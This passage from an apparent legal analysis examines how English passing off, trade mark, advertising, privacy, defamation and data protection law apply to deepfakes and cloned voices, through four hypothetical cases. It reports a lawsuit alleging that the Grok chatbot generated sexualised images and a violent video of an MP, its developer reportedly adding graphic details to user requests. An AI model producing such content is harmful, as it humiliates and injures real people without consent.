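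Passing off usually doesn't cover a replica that isn't used to sell anything. If someone clones an actor's voice to make him read out insults and posts the recording for free, it may damage his reputation more than a T-shirt with his face on it would. But the recording doesn't persuade anybody to buy goods or services in the belief that he endorses them.

Passing off is difficult to prove for a voice, even in commercial use. Irvine's face was recognisable, and the station's own account of the joke depended on people recognising it, but a company can sell a cloned voice under an invented name without mentioning the person it came from. To win a passing off claim in England over OpenAI's Sky voice, Scarlett Johansson would have had to show that a substantial number of users thought she had agreed to supply it, and that this belief influenced them to use the product. Users who merely liked a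 voice that sounded like hers would not have helped her claim, just as shoppers who merely wanted a picture of Rihanna did not help Rihanna's.

### Registering a face, a phrase or a voice clip

The owner of a registered trade mark does not have to prove goodwill afresh in each dispute. Squire Patton Boggs' *From the Oche to the IPO* (2026) explains that the Trade Marks Act 1994 allows "any sign" that meets its conditions to be registered. The applicant must represent the sign clearly and precisely, and the sign must be able to distinguish one business's goods or services from another's. The applicant also chooses which classes of goods and services the registration will cover.

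The Rihanna T-shirt case shows how useful registering a name as a trade mark can be. Topshop first called the T-shirt a "Rihanna tank" online, then removed her name within about a week. Mr Justice Birss had no doubt that Topshop removed it because she had registered her name as a trade mark for clothing. Topshop kept selling the T-shirt with her photograph on it for another five months.

Several British celebrities have also registered their faces, or applied to. Damon Hill, another racing driver, registered an image of his eyes looking through his helmet in 1997, according to Solicitors Journal's *Protecting your face*. The footballer Cole Palmer has UK registrations for his face and for a clip of his shivering goal celebration, which is about as close as trade mark law comes to protecting a mannerism. Luke Littler, the darts champion, applied in March 2026 to register his face for goods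 that include computer games and, as Squire Patton Boggs notes, dartboard lights.

Jeremy Clarkson's registration has the clearest connection with deepfakes. The television presenter applied after fraudsters used his image and voice to promote cryptocurrency schemes, according to the trade mark attorneys Boult Wade Tennant, and his face became a registered UK mark in January 2026. He also applied to register his name. That application, published in the UKIPO's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/046* (2025), covers entertainment and various kinds of software, including software for making AI-generated content. It does not cover financial services (class 36), so the name mark is poorly suited to challenging the cryptocurrency adverts.

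American performers have concentrated on registering recordings. Matthew McConaughey has registered eight US trade marks, including clips of himself and his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright". According to Jenkins (2026), in *Trade marking the tune*, Taylor Swift applied in spring 2026 to register an image of herself on stage and two spoken greetings, "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift". These US filings give neither performer any rights in Britain, but a British performer could file similar applications here.

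It is doubtful that McConaughey's trade marks would work against a deepfake. CMS's *Can trade mark rights be used to take down deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical fake recording of him praising the law firm's approach. CMS thinks he would be unlikely to win because his marks cover particular clips, not his voice. Marks & Clerk's *Deepfakes and trade mark law* is a little more hopeful. It agrees that the marks look narrow but says he could in principle use them against a commercial deepfake. CMS's view is more convincing where the replica speaks new words. Clones are valuable because they can say things the original speaker never recorded, while a trade mark protects a fixed sign and signs close to it. McConaughey's position is stronger against a replica that repeats his catchphrase in his style.

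A photograph has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a deepfake can show the face from another angle, at another age or in another mood. Registered face marks may also be invalid. In 1999 the Court of Appeal refused to let the successor to Elvis Presley's merchandising business register his name as a trade mark for toiletries. The judges reasoned that people bought Elvis products because they carried his name, not because they relied on the name to identify the maker. A defendant could make the same argument about a face on a mug.

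The EU's trade mark office has had similar doubts about registering faces. Marks & Clerk's *Can a face be registered as a trade mark* reports that the office's Grand Board of Appeal took up the case of Jan Smit, a Dutch singer who applied in 2015 to register a photograph of himself. The Board's decision would not bind British courts, but they might find its reasoning persuasive.

Even a valid mark only covers use "in the course of trade", so it doesn't cover a private user's abusive video, and it has limited value against goods outside the registered classes. Solicitors Journal describes the strategy as largely untested and suggests that its most practical use may be in takedown requests. An online platform can check a registration certificate more easily than it can judge whether a video misleads customers. A mark also gives a celebrity something definite to license. But the owner has to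 register in advance and pay for each class, which hardly anyone outside public life would think of doing.

### The advertising rules

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. It applies a code written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) to most British advertising outside television and radio, including online adverts. A person can complain to the ASA without proving goodwill or hiring a lawyer.

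Rule 6.1, in CAP's *Privacy*, forbids marketers to portray or refer to anyone unfairly "in an adverse or offensive way" without written permission. Otherwise, it only urges them to get permission before showing a member of the public, referring to a well-known person or implying that somebody personally approves of the product. The rule comes close to a personality right but falls short of one, because an advertiser who uses a flattering replica without permission may not have broken it.

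In practice the ASA has read the rule more strictly than that. A wind farm developer used photographs of a man in a way that falsely suggested he supported the project. The ASA ruled that this was unfair to him, and its guidance, *Privacy in marketing communications*, says that a portrayal need not be offensive to be unfair. In 2011 the ASA upheld a complaint from a woman whose picture had appeared in an advert for a wrinkle treatment without her permission, according to CAP's *Privacy permission*. Neither ruling depended on the person being famous, so the rule can help people whom passing off does not protect. But it does not bar impersonators or caricatures.

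Separate rules against misleading advertising cover the clearest cases of deepfake misuse. The Advertising Standards Authority's *AI and Deepfakes* warns that an AI-generated celebrity endorsement probably breaches the advertising code if it looks real enough to mislead consumers. Advertisers remain responsible for what their AI tools produce and where automated systems place it. The ASA says it does not regulate personality rights, so it would judge such an advert mainly by its effect on consumers rather than the performer's loss.

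Broadcasters follow a different code, which is stricter for television than for radio, where a cloned voice is most convincing. Television adverts must not feature, caricature or refer to living people without their permission, apart from limited exceptions, according to the industry guidance *NOG 6. Privacy*. A radio advert may refer to or portray a living person without permission if it is not offensive, adverse or defamatory and does not falsely imply an endorsement. Radiocentre's *Protection of Privacy* strongly recommends getting permission anyway.

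The ASA's main weakness is enforcement, because it cannot impose fines or award compensation. It can publicise a breach and work with media companies to block an advert, and CMS considers these measures more effective than the ASA's reputation as a soft regulator suggests. If an advertiser still refuses to comply, the ASA can refer the case to Trading Standards, the local authority services that enforce consumer law, or to Ofcom for broadcast adverts. Trading Standards decides for itself whether to act, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*.

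The Competition and Markets Authority is a larger threat because it can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide group turnover under a 2024 consumer law. The risk of such a fine should deter a supermarket chain, but it will not deter a fraudster who closes one website and opens another. The person in the advert would receive none of the money.

### The vitamin advert and the cloned narrator

The film star in Case A has a strong claim in passing off. He has a significant reputation, and a video in which he appears to recommend the pills is at least as clear an endorsement as Irvine holding a radio. The lie is material because it led many customers to buy the pills. It does not help the company that the pills are genuine or that he has never worked in the health business. Birss held that the quality of Topshop's T-shirt was no defence because it was for Rihanna to choose what the public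 thought she endorsed, and the same reasoning applies to the actor.

The actor could ask for an injunction and the fee the company would have had to pay him. If he has always refused to advertise anything, though, the court might well award less than he thinks his name is worth. The company takes payments from customers, so his lawyers have a better chance of tracing it than of tracing an anonymous account, although enforcing a judgment abroad is slow.

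If a deepfake of an actor is used to advertise vitamin pills, a trade mark would help him only if he had registered his face in the right class. Vitamin pills belong in class 5, which an actor thinking about films and merchandise could easily leave out. Marks with a reputation get some protection outside their classes, but he would have to show that the public recognises the registered picture as a brand, not just as his face. He can also complain to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which would very probably find the advert misleading and could get it blocked before a full trial would end. He may have claims in defamation or privacy over the video too.

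The actor would lose his best claim if the company kept the replica but added a clear spoken statement that he has nothing to do with the product, even though the company would still be using his face to sell the pills.

The narrator in Case B has goodwill even though few listeners know her. Her customers are the publishers and training companies that hire her, and after fifteen years they surely know her. She would struggle to show misrepresentation, because the software company never connects the voice with her. Its subscribers want a pleasant, clear voice at a low price, which is what they get. For the purposes of passing off, her clients have only moved to a cheaper competitor.

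She might argue that her former clients are an exception, because some may have recognised her voice in the product and assumed that she had licensed it. She would have to prove that this false belief influenced their decision to subscribe, and that there were enough such clients to count as a substantial part of the market. Her claim would fail if they subscribed because the software was cheap. It would be stronger if the company hinted to publishers that an experienced audiobook narrator had approved the voice, and they could tell whom it meant, but a careful company would avoid such hints.

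Neither trade mark law nor the advertising rules would help her much more. She could have registered a short recording of herself as a sound mark, but the clone will read other people's words, and a mark in one clip would hardly cover them. The ASA regulates the company's adverts, not the voice product. Even if an advert used the clone, it might not "portray" her under rule 6.1 because so few people could identify her, and it would not be adverse or offensive. These laws were never meant to prevent the loss of livelihood that Equity fears most.

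The woman in Case C has no claim here, because she has no goodwill and the man who made the video is not selling anything. The candidate in Case D would probably fail too, because the anonymous account offers no goods or services and her standing with voters is not a trading reputation.

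## Privacy and defamation

The woman in Case C has no goodwill to protect, but she has a private life and a reputation. English law protects private life mainly through the tort of misuse of private information, which covers information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation. Neither tort requires the victim to be famous or the wrongdoer to have wanted to sell anything.

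Privacy and defamation claims developed largely around newspapers, and neither fits deepfakes well. Most privacy cases concern true but secret information, whereas a deepfake shows something that never happened. Defamation covers falsehoods, but it may provide no remedy once viewers know that the video is fake.

### The two-stage test

In February 2001 the *Daily Mirror* revealed that the model Naomi Campbell, who had publicly denied taking drugs, was going to Narcotics Anonymous. A photographer hiding in a parked car had photographed her in the street outside a meeting. Campbell accepted that her denials entitled the paper to report that she was an addict and was having treatment. She sued over the photographs and the details of her treatment.

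A claim for breach of confidence originally required a confidential relationship between the two sides. In the House of Lords' *Campbell v. MGN Limited* (2004), Lord Nicholls explained that this requirement had gone and that "misuse of private information" was now a better name for the claim. The claimant must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did, the court weighs her right to respect for private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, against the publisher's right to freedom of expression, under Article 10. Neither right automatically takes priority. Campbell won by three votes to two, according to Law Gazette's *A model case?*, and recovered the £3,500 that the trial judge had awarded her.

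The photograph showed her on a doorstep in jeans and a baseball cap, and would have been unremarkable in a different article. It became intrusive because the story revealed that she was at a drug therapy session. In *Saving 'Souls'?*, the legal scholar Moosavian (2026) compares this with a deepfake, which can take a harmless photograph from a public website and put the face into a sexual scene.

Judges look at all the circumstances to decide whether an expectation of privacy was reasonable. The Court of Appeal in *Murray v Big Pictures UK Ltd* (2008) listed the main ones, including what the claimant was doing, where they were, whether they consented, how the publication affected them and how the publisher got the information. Some of these make little sense for a deepfake, because the scene has no location and the publisher made up the information. In 2022 the Supreme Court approved a list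 that is easier to apply, which names types of information that are normally private, such as nudity, health and the intimate details of relationships.

### Faces in public and pictures for sale

A face in a public place is not usually private. Elton John, for instance, failed in a claim over a photograph taken secretly of him in the street. Courts protect children more readily. In 2012 a photographer followed the musician Paul Weller and three of his children on a family outing in California, and MailOnline published the pictures without obscuring the children's faces. The High Court awarded the children £10,000 between them, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Weller v Associated Newspapers* (2015). The award depended on the children's age and the family setting as well as their faces, so it does not give adults a general right to stop people photographing them in public.

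*Douglas v Hello!* concerned unauthorised photographs of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones's wedding. The couple had sold *OK!* magazine exclusive rights to the wedding photographs and banned guests from taking their own, but a photographer got in and *Hello!* published his pictures. The High Court awarded the couple £14,750 for distress and inconvenience and *OK!* about £1 million for its commercial loss, according to Swan Turton's *The House of Lords makes it a mixed day for the press*. The Court of Appeal overturned *OK!*'s award, but a majority of the Law Lords restored it in 2007.

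Celebrities can therefore sell control over pictures of a private event. But Lord Hoffmann, who gave the leading speech, denied that the decision created an image right. *OK!* had paid for information that the couple had kept confidential. If *Hello!* had instead generated pictures of the wedding without getting a photographer inside, it is hard to see what confidential information it would have taken.

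The European Court of Human Rights has come closer to recognising a right in one's image. In *Reklos v Greece* (2009), a photographer took pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' permission. The court called a person's image "one of the chief attributes of his or her personality" and recognised a right to control its use. English judges have quoted this passage, including in Weller's case, but still deny that English law has an image right.

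Moosavian argues that a deepfake case will force the English courts to choose between *Reklos* and the traditional English view. If they followed *Reklos* fully, any use of a person's face in a deepfake would engage Article 8, and the claim might cover making or keeping the file as well as publishing it. In its letter, Equity asks for protection from the time a deepfake is made. On the traditional view, the claimant has to show that the particular picture depicts something private, and she has much less protection before publication. The courts are more likely to take the traditional view, because the rulings that deny an image right come from the highest court.

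Even *Reklos* would not help everyone. Moosavian accepts that the tort is poorly suited to "forced faming", Bosher's term for when a harmless clip makes an unknown person famous against her will.

### Can an invented scene be private?

Loreena McKennitt, a Canadian folk singer, sued a former friend, Niema Ash, over a book about their friendship. McKennitt said parts of it were untrue. Ash replied that Article 8 did not protect falsehoods and that McKennitt should have sued for defamation. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006). According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the question was whether the information was private, not whether it was true.

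This rule has practical advantages. Without it, a claimant trying to stop a story about her sex life might have to tell the court which parts were accurate. A false story can also draw attention to private matters, as a true one does. In *Cooper v Turrell* (2011), a man wrongly announced that a chief executive had a brain tumour. The executive then felt compelled to tell his board and clients about his real health.

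*P v Quigley* (2008) is closer to a deepfake. The defendant planned to publish a novella online that showed a thinly disguised couple in invented sexual activities. Mr Justice Eady granted an injunction because publication would intrude on an intimate part of their lives. According to Moosavian, Mr Justice Fordham treated the principle that truth is irrelevant as allowing some nuance in the High Court case *Joseph Alexander Mullen v Oliver Lyles* (2025). Falsity can also matter when the court balances the two rights, because a false account usually contributes less to public debate.

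Moosavian argues that images should follow the same rule. If Quigley could not publish a written fantasy about the couple, it would be odd to let him publish a realistic video of it, especially as judges generally regard pictures as more intrusive than words. The lawyer Kelsey Farish, by contrast, argued in 2020 that misuse of private information would not protect the targets of deepfakes, and favoured an American-style publicity right. Much of the other academic work on sexual deepfakes, including a 2025 article by Clare McGlynn and Ruya Tuna Toparlak, concerns criminal law.

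Moosavian's argument is convincing for sexual deepfakes, but earlier cases on altered photographs do little to confirm it. In one Northern Irish case the judge found the photograph was genuine, and in another the newspaper had only cropped and enlarged the pictures. A 2017 English case did involve altered intimate images, but the judge considered them together with a series of false written allegations.

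### The first deepfake claim

The Labour MP Jess Asato has brought the first reported English claim over deepfakes. In January 2026 she criticised the use of Grok, an AI chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Users of the social network X then had it produce sexualised images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). One video, based on a television interview with her, showed a group of men assaulting her. Asato sued Grok's developer, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law.

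In its defence, dated 29 October, the company said it had removed that video and other images that broke its terms. It had left some up. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's argument that reasonable viewers would see these as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and that Asato therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

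This argument has some force, because many of the cases on false information involved stories that readers might have believed. *Quigley* is the best answer, since the novella was fiction. The company could reply that readers who recognised the couple may have suspected the book was based on real events. But an image can be humiliating without viewers believing it. A woman may also not want her colleagues looking at a detailed naked body with her face on it, even if they know the body is not hers.

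Asato may have more difficulty showing that the company is responsible, because users typed the requests, whereas a newspaper chooses what it prints. She says the company rewrote the users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If she proves this, the company will look much more like a publisher than a manufacturer whose customers misused a tool.

### Free expression and satire

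If Asato passes the first stage, the court will weigh her privacy against freedom of expression. In *How misuse of private information can protect the targets of unauthorised intimate deepfakes*, Moosavian (2026) expects this weighing to be fairly easy in intimate deepfake cases. English courts have given little weight to the publication of real sexual footage, even when it shows a public figure, and a fake adds no more to public debate.

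Satire is a harder case. An Austrian artist painted well-known people, including politicians and Mother Teresa, in sexual acts and stuck photographs of their faces onto the bodies. An Austrian court banned the painting's exhibition after one of the politicians complained. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2007 that the ban breached Article 10, partly because nobody could think that the painting revealed details of the man's private life, and it used exaggeration to comment on his public role.

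Moosavian would therefore wait until the second stage to consider whether a deepfake is obviously fictional, and would treat this as one factor among several. This seems better than SpaceXSI's approach, under which an obvious fake would fall outside privacy law. Moosavian's approach could still allow a grotesque video that mocks a minister's policies, but a user who merely asks a chatbot to undress the minister could not rely on satire so easily.

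### What defamation requires

A defamation claimant must show that the defendant published a statement about her to somebody else, and that it would make people think substantially worse of her. A video can count as a statement. She does not have to prove that the defendant meant harm or knew the statement was false, so people who share a convincing deepfake in good faith may be liable.

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 also requires that the publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that this depends on the statement's actual effect, not just on how bad the words sound. A claimant may therefore need evidence of who saw the deepfake and whether they believed it.

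Truth is a complete defence to defamation, even when the footage is fake, but the defendant must prove that the allegation is true. If someone faked a video of a councillor taking a bribe, and the councillor really had taken one, he would probably lose a defamation case, although he never authorised the replica and the scene never took place. A personality right could still give him a claim.

The defence of honest opinion protects comment, but the statement must indicate what the opinion is based on. Wiggin explains that Lord Justice Warby treated this as a separate question from whether the basis is true. Someone who posts a fake speech and calls the person shown a disgrace would meet that requirement. But an honest person must also have been able to hold the opinion based on facts that existed at the time, and a fake speech is not such a fact. Another defence protects people who reasonably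 believed that publication was in the public interest, which could help a newspaper that checked a viral video carefully before reporting it. Privilege protects statements on particular occasions, such as debates in Parliament.

Claimants normally have only a year to sue for defamation. A claim also ends when the claimant dies, so defamation law cannot give a film star's family the control over replicas that Equity wants.

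### Charleston and the soap actors

Long before generative AI, two actors sued over pictures that put their faces on other people's bodies. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played Madge and Harold, a married couple in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The makers of a pornographic computer game had used their faces without permission. The *News of the World* reported on the game and printed two pictures from it, which showed the actors' faces on a man and a woman in sexual poses. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the headline was "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The article explained that the game had used the actors' faces without their knowledge.

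The actors sued the newspaper for libel, which is defamation in a lasting form such as print. They conceded that the article as a whole did not defame them, but complained that some people would read only the headlines, look at the pictures, and conclude that the two actors had posed for pornography. The trial judge dismissed the claim, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

On 30 March 1995 the House of Lords unanimously did the same. *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* (Tan, 1995) reports that Lord Bridge relied on the rule that a publication has a single meaning in libel. The court decides what an ordinary, reasonable and fair-minded reader would take from the whole publication, then assumes that every reader understood it that way. It cannot divide readers into groups and award damages for what one group wrongly believed. Lord Bridge added that people who looked only at the headlines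 and photographs could hardly count as ordinary, reasonable readers.

Lawyers call this the "bane and antidote" rule, because text in one part of a publication can cure the harm done by another. The antidote has to be strong enough, and Lord Bridge accepted that the prominence of each part matters. According to The Independent, the Court of Appeal had warned that an explanation in a less than obvious place might not work. Because of the actors' concession, no court had to decide whether this explanation was prominent enough. The judges also did not decide whether the game itself was defamatory, since the actors had sued only the newspaper.

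The decision still protects publishers. In 2023 the *Daily Mail* printed pictures of Dale Vince, a Labour donor, beside a headline about the party repaying £100,000 to a "sex pest" donor. A judge dismissed Vince's libel claim because the full article made clear that the headline referred to another man. In *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026), the Court of Appeal gave him a remedy under data protection law and accepted that many readers do not look beyond headlines and pictures.

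Sutherland (2026), in *Case Law*, warns that this remedy could upset the balance between reputation and free expression in defamation law. Inforrm (2026) replies that many practitioners find *Charleston* hard to reconcile with basic fairness. *Charleston*'s critics have the stronger case online, where people often see an image in a feed and never open the article.

### A deepfake labelled as fake

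*Charleston* suggests that a clear label will usually defeat a defamation claim. If the words "AI-generated: this never happened" stay on the screen throughout a video, an ordinary viewer will not think the person in it did what it shows. A hashtag at the bottom of a long caption is much less likely to be enough. The label may disappear when somebody copies the video. The new post is a separate publication, so its meaning depends on what its viewers see.

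Labelling a deepfake as artificial does not always remove a defamatory accusation. A video captioned "AI reconstruction" may tell viewers that the footage is artificial and still suggest that the events happened. If it shows a teacher stealing from the school safe, the teacher could still sue for defamation.

A label has less effect on a privacy claim. Charleston and Smith sued years before the courts recognised the modern claim for misuse of private information, which would give them a better chance today. The newspaper could argue that the public had an interest in learning about the game, but it could have reported the story without printing the pictures.

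### Malicious falsehood and harassment

Two other claims, malicious falsehood and harassment, can fill some of the gaps. Malicious falsehood covers a false statement that causes financial loss, or in many cases is likely to, even if it does not harm anyone's reputation. The claimant must prove malice, for example by showing that the defendant knew the statement was false. In 1990 the television actor Gorden Kaye used it to stop a newspaper from claiming that he had agreed to an interview, after its journalists had entered his hospital room while he was seriously ill. According to Inforrm, the Court of Appeal refused to apply the single-meaning rule to this tort in a 2010 case about Asda's food labels. A claimant might therefore be able to rely on viewers who missed the label on a deepfake. Harassment requires a course of conduct that the defendant knows or ought to know amounts to harassment,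 with at least two incidents if there is only one victim. The claim works better against someone who keeps posting new fakes of the same woman than against someone who posts one video and stops. She could seek an injunction and damages for anxiety.

### The sexualised video

The woman in Case C has a good claim for misuse of private information. Nudity and sexual conduct are normally private, and she did not consent to the video. The man will say that he took the photographs from her own social media account. In *Hussain v Rahman* (2024), the judge held that looking at a woman's online photographs did not breach her privacy but that sending them to her father did, though she still lost when the judge balanced the competing rights. The man in Case C used his former colleague's photographs far more intrusively by turning them into a sexual video, and he has almost nothing to weigh against her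 privacy.

Some viewers realised the video was fake, but that should not matter because others believed it. SpaceXSI's argument concerns images that no sensible person would mistake for real, so it would not help this man much even if it succeeded in Asato's case.

She could ask for an injunction before trial and an order keeping her name secret. Courts can also make orders against people the claimant cannot name, which would help if others had posted copies anonymously. Damages can cover distress. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), a High Court judge awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her naked and put the images online. The woman in Case C might receive less because the body in the video is not hers. Making the video may also be a crime, but the cost of a civil claim would still be an obstacle.

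Defamation would be less useful. She would have to argue that people who believed the video was real thought worse of her for appearing in it. Some probably did, because many people still judge women more harshly than men for sexual behaviour, but the argument is an unpleasant one to make. The man could also defeat the claim by clearly labelling the video as fake, which would do little to ease her distress.

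### The fabricated speech

The candidate in Case D has little chance of winning a privacy claim. The Supreme Court lists political opinions as information that is normally private, but a candidate's plans for the local hospital are public business. She objects that the video misrepresents her position to voters, not that it exposes her private life.

The video may not be defamatory, although defamation seems the obvious claim. The test is whether a statement would lower someone in the eyes of reasonable people generally. Wanting to close a hospital is a lawful political position, even if a very unpopular one, and reasonable people disagree about it. Her case would be much stronger if she had campaigned to save this hospital, because the video would then make her look like a liar. She could also sue more easily over fake racist remarks than over a fake policy.

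She would also have to prove serious harm. She could point to voters who believed the video if she lost narrowly, but after a comfortable win the defendant would say that her reputation had survived.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than the legal test. Courts rarely grant an injunction before a defamation trial if the defendant says he can defend the claim. An anonymous deepfake maker may not appear in court to say this, but he may also ignore any order. Suing the platform may be no quicker, because the Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a defence if they follow a set procedure after a complaint. That procedure can give the person who posted the video five days to reply, but the election is only three days away.

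### The vitamin advert

Defamation law would do little for the film star in Case A unless the advert made him look dishonest or foolish. In 1931 the House of Lords allowed an amateur golfer, Cyril Tolley, to sue over a chocolate advert that used a caricature of him, because people might think he had taken money and so betrayed his amateur status. Actors often advertise products, and these pills are genuine. The film star would have a better claim if he had publicly promised never to do adverts, or had campaigned against vitamin pills.

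The advert does not reveal anything private either. That would change if the script had him say the pills cured his depression, since health is private whether the illness is real or invented. Malicious falsehood is more promising, because the company knew he had never recommended its pills. He would have to show actual or likely financial loss, perhaps because a rival vitamin brand would no longer hire him. He already has a strong claim for false endorsement in passing off, so his lawyers would probably add malicious falsehood only as a fallback.

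## Data protection

The narrator in Case B has lost work, but passing off and privacy law do little for her because nobody deceived her clients about the voice or exposed anything private about her. Data protection law looks more promising. The UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, applies to almost any use of a computer to handle information about an identifiable living person, even if the information isn't private. She doesn't need to be famous, own the copyright in her recordings or show that anyone was fooled.

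The law's main purpose is to regulate how organisations handle information, however, and it often lets them use that information without the person's agreement.

### Faces and voices as personal data

Personal data is information that relates to a living person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives an example in *Biometric recognition*. A recording of a staff meeting contains a worker's personal data because her employer recognises her voice, even though she never says her name.

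A photograph of a stranger can also count as personal data, because anyone can run it through a facial recognition search engine. The narrator's recordings clearly count, since her clients know who made them. The clone is a slightly harder case because the company sells it under an invented name. But the company knows whose recordings it used, and some former clients may recognise her, so it would struggle to argue that the voice is unrelated to her.

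A deepfake can be personal data even though it is false. A video of a named woman doing something she never did is still information about her, and the inaccuracy gives her another ground for complaint because the law requires personal data to be accurate. Jon Belcher, a data protection lawyer, argued in March 2026 that making an AI deepfake of a real person amounts to processing personal data, according to Excello Law's *Jon Belcher calls for action on deepfakes and data misuse*.

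### Lawful bases and rights

Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs a lawful basis for each use, such as the person's consent or a contract with her. It can also rely on "legitimate interests", which lets it use the data without her consent if it has a genuine purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and her interests do not outweigh its own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of recognised interests for which controllers can skip this weighing. The list covers matters such as crime, emergencies and safeguarding, so it would not help a company that sells cloned voices.

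A person can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about her and ask where the data came from. The controller normally has a month to reply and cannot charge. If it relies on legitimate interests to use the data, she can object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. She can have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased, for example if her objection succeeds or the use was unlawful. If the controller refuses, she can complain to the ICO for free or ask a court for an order and compensation.

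### From the recording to the finished clip

A company that copies a narrator's audiobooks from the internet becomes a controller when it collects them. If it buys the recordings from one of her clients, the client is also a controller and needs a lawful basis for handing them over. The company should normally tell her within a month that it has her data, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. This exemption is easier to justify for a company with data on millions of strangers than for one that chose a particular narrator.

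Developers often don't tell people that their data is being used to train AI. According to the ICO's *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, many developers who train AI on material scraped from the web fail to meet their basic transparency duties. People can't object to a use they don't know about, so this failure weakens all their other data protection rights.

The ICO concluded that legitimate interests is the only lawful basis that could cover training on scraped data. Developers cannot rely on contract because they have none with the people whose data they scrape. Consent fails because those people could not have expected this use and could not easily withdraw consent later, since removing their data might mean retraining the model. Even when a performer deals with the developer directly, the ICO doubts that her consent would be freely given, because the developer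 may have much more power. Onwurah would nevertheless require explicit consent for digital twins, with some exemptions.

Developers can therefore train on performers without permission, provided they pass the legitimate interests test. The ICO initially thought most generative AI training would need scraped data. The creative industries, the best-represented sector in its consultation, replied that developers could license datasets from publishers. The ICO now expects developers to explain why such alternatives are unsuitable. It also tells them to consider the financial effect on the people in the data. Its example, which is very close to Case B, is a fashion model who loses income when an avatar made from her data replaces her in a show.

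Responsibility is harder to allocate once customers generate clips. A publisher that types in a novel decides what the voice will read, so it is a controller for that use. The software company may act only on the publisher's instructions when it handles the text, but it remains responsible for choosing the narrator and building the voice. Jess Asato's claim against Grok's developer raises a similar question about who is responsible.

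Whoever posts the clip is normally a data controller as well. Whether the platform is one is less settled. In December 2025 the EU's highest court held that an online marketplace was a controller for an advert in which an anonymous user had used a woman's photographs and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. British courts may consider that decision but do not have to follow it. If they followed it, platforms would find it harder to treat a deepfake as solely the user's responsibility.

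### When a voice is biometric data

The UK GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health, political opinions and sex life. To process this data, a controller needs a lawful basis and a second justification from a short list, such as explicit consent. Biometric data can fall into this category, but most recordings of faces and voices do not.

Under the ICO's guidance, biometric data must relate to someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. These include the face, voice, gestures, eye movements and gait, so they cover the mannerisms and movements in Equity's letter. The data must also result from technical processing that can accurately single the person out. An ordinary photograph or recording does not meet this condition, but a set of measurements extracted from it may.

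The list of numbers that represents a cloned voice could well be biometric data in this sense. But it is special category data only if the controller uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" somebody. A bank that checks a caller's voice against a stored voiceprint has that purpose. A cloning company usually does not, because its aim is to reproduce the narrator's voice and it doesn't need to identify her. The bank therefore needs the stronger justification and the cloning company probably doesn't, although the clone could do her much more harm than a bank's voice check.

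The rule can make a safeguard harder to operate than the cloning itself. If a service asks a customer to read a sentence aloud and checks that the voice matches the uploaded sample, the check identifies the customer, so the stricter rules apply. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the 2025 Act, so its interpretation may change.

Other special categories depend on what the information is about. A sexual deepfake of a woman arguably concerns her sex life, and a fabricated speech attributed to a candidate concerns the candidate's political opinions, although it is less clear that these categories cover invented information.

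### Removing a voice from a model

Even if the company deletes the narrator's recordings, it may still have a model trained on them. Whether that model contains her personal data is disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because training turns text into mathematical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, was more cautious that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from the model or obtain it by asking questions.

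The Board's view makes more sense for voices. A general speech model trained on thousands of speakers may retain nothing traceable to one narrator, and she would have little hope of making the developer retrain it. But cloning her voice also requires a voice profile or a version of the model adjusted to her recordings. Either one exists to reproduce one identifiable person, and the company can delete it without changing the general model. She should therefore ask the company to delete it as well as the recordings.

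An actor's data protection argument weakens if a company blends her voice with nine others until nobody can recognise any of them. The company would still have had to justify using her recordings, but the finished voice might no longer relate to her.

### Exemptions and makers abroad

The UK GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. Someone who animates a photograph of their grandfather for his birthday is probably exempt, but someone who posts a replica on a public website is not. The exemption covers only the individual user, so a company that supplies an app for making replicas cannot rely on it.

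Journalists, artists and writers have a wider exemption from many of the rules, including those on access, objection and erasure. To use it, they must be working towards publication, reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest, and reasonably believe that following the rule would be incompatible with their work. This leaves room for satire and documentaries. Because a film is an artistic work, the exemption may also help some of the producers Equity's members worry about, but a producer would struggle to show that asking for the actor's permission was incompatible with making a drama.

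British data protection law covers a company with no base in Britain if it offers goods or services to people in Britain, or monitors their behaviour there, and uses their data in connection with that. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, but an appeal tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the company's activities fell within British data protection law. A small cloning business abroad might close before a case this long ended.

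Data protection law covers only living people, so an actor's family cannot use it to object to a replica made after the actor's death. Equity, by contrast, wants personality rights to continue after death.

### Proving damage

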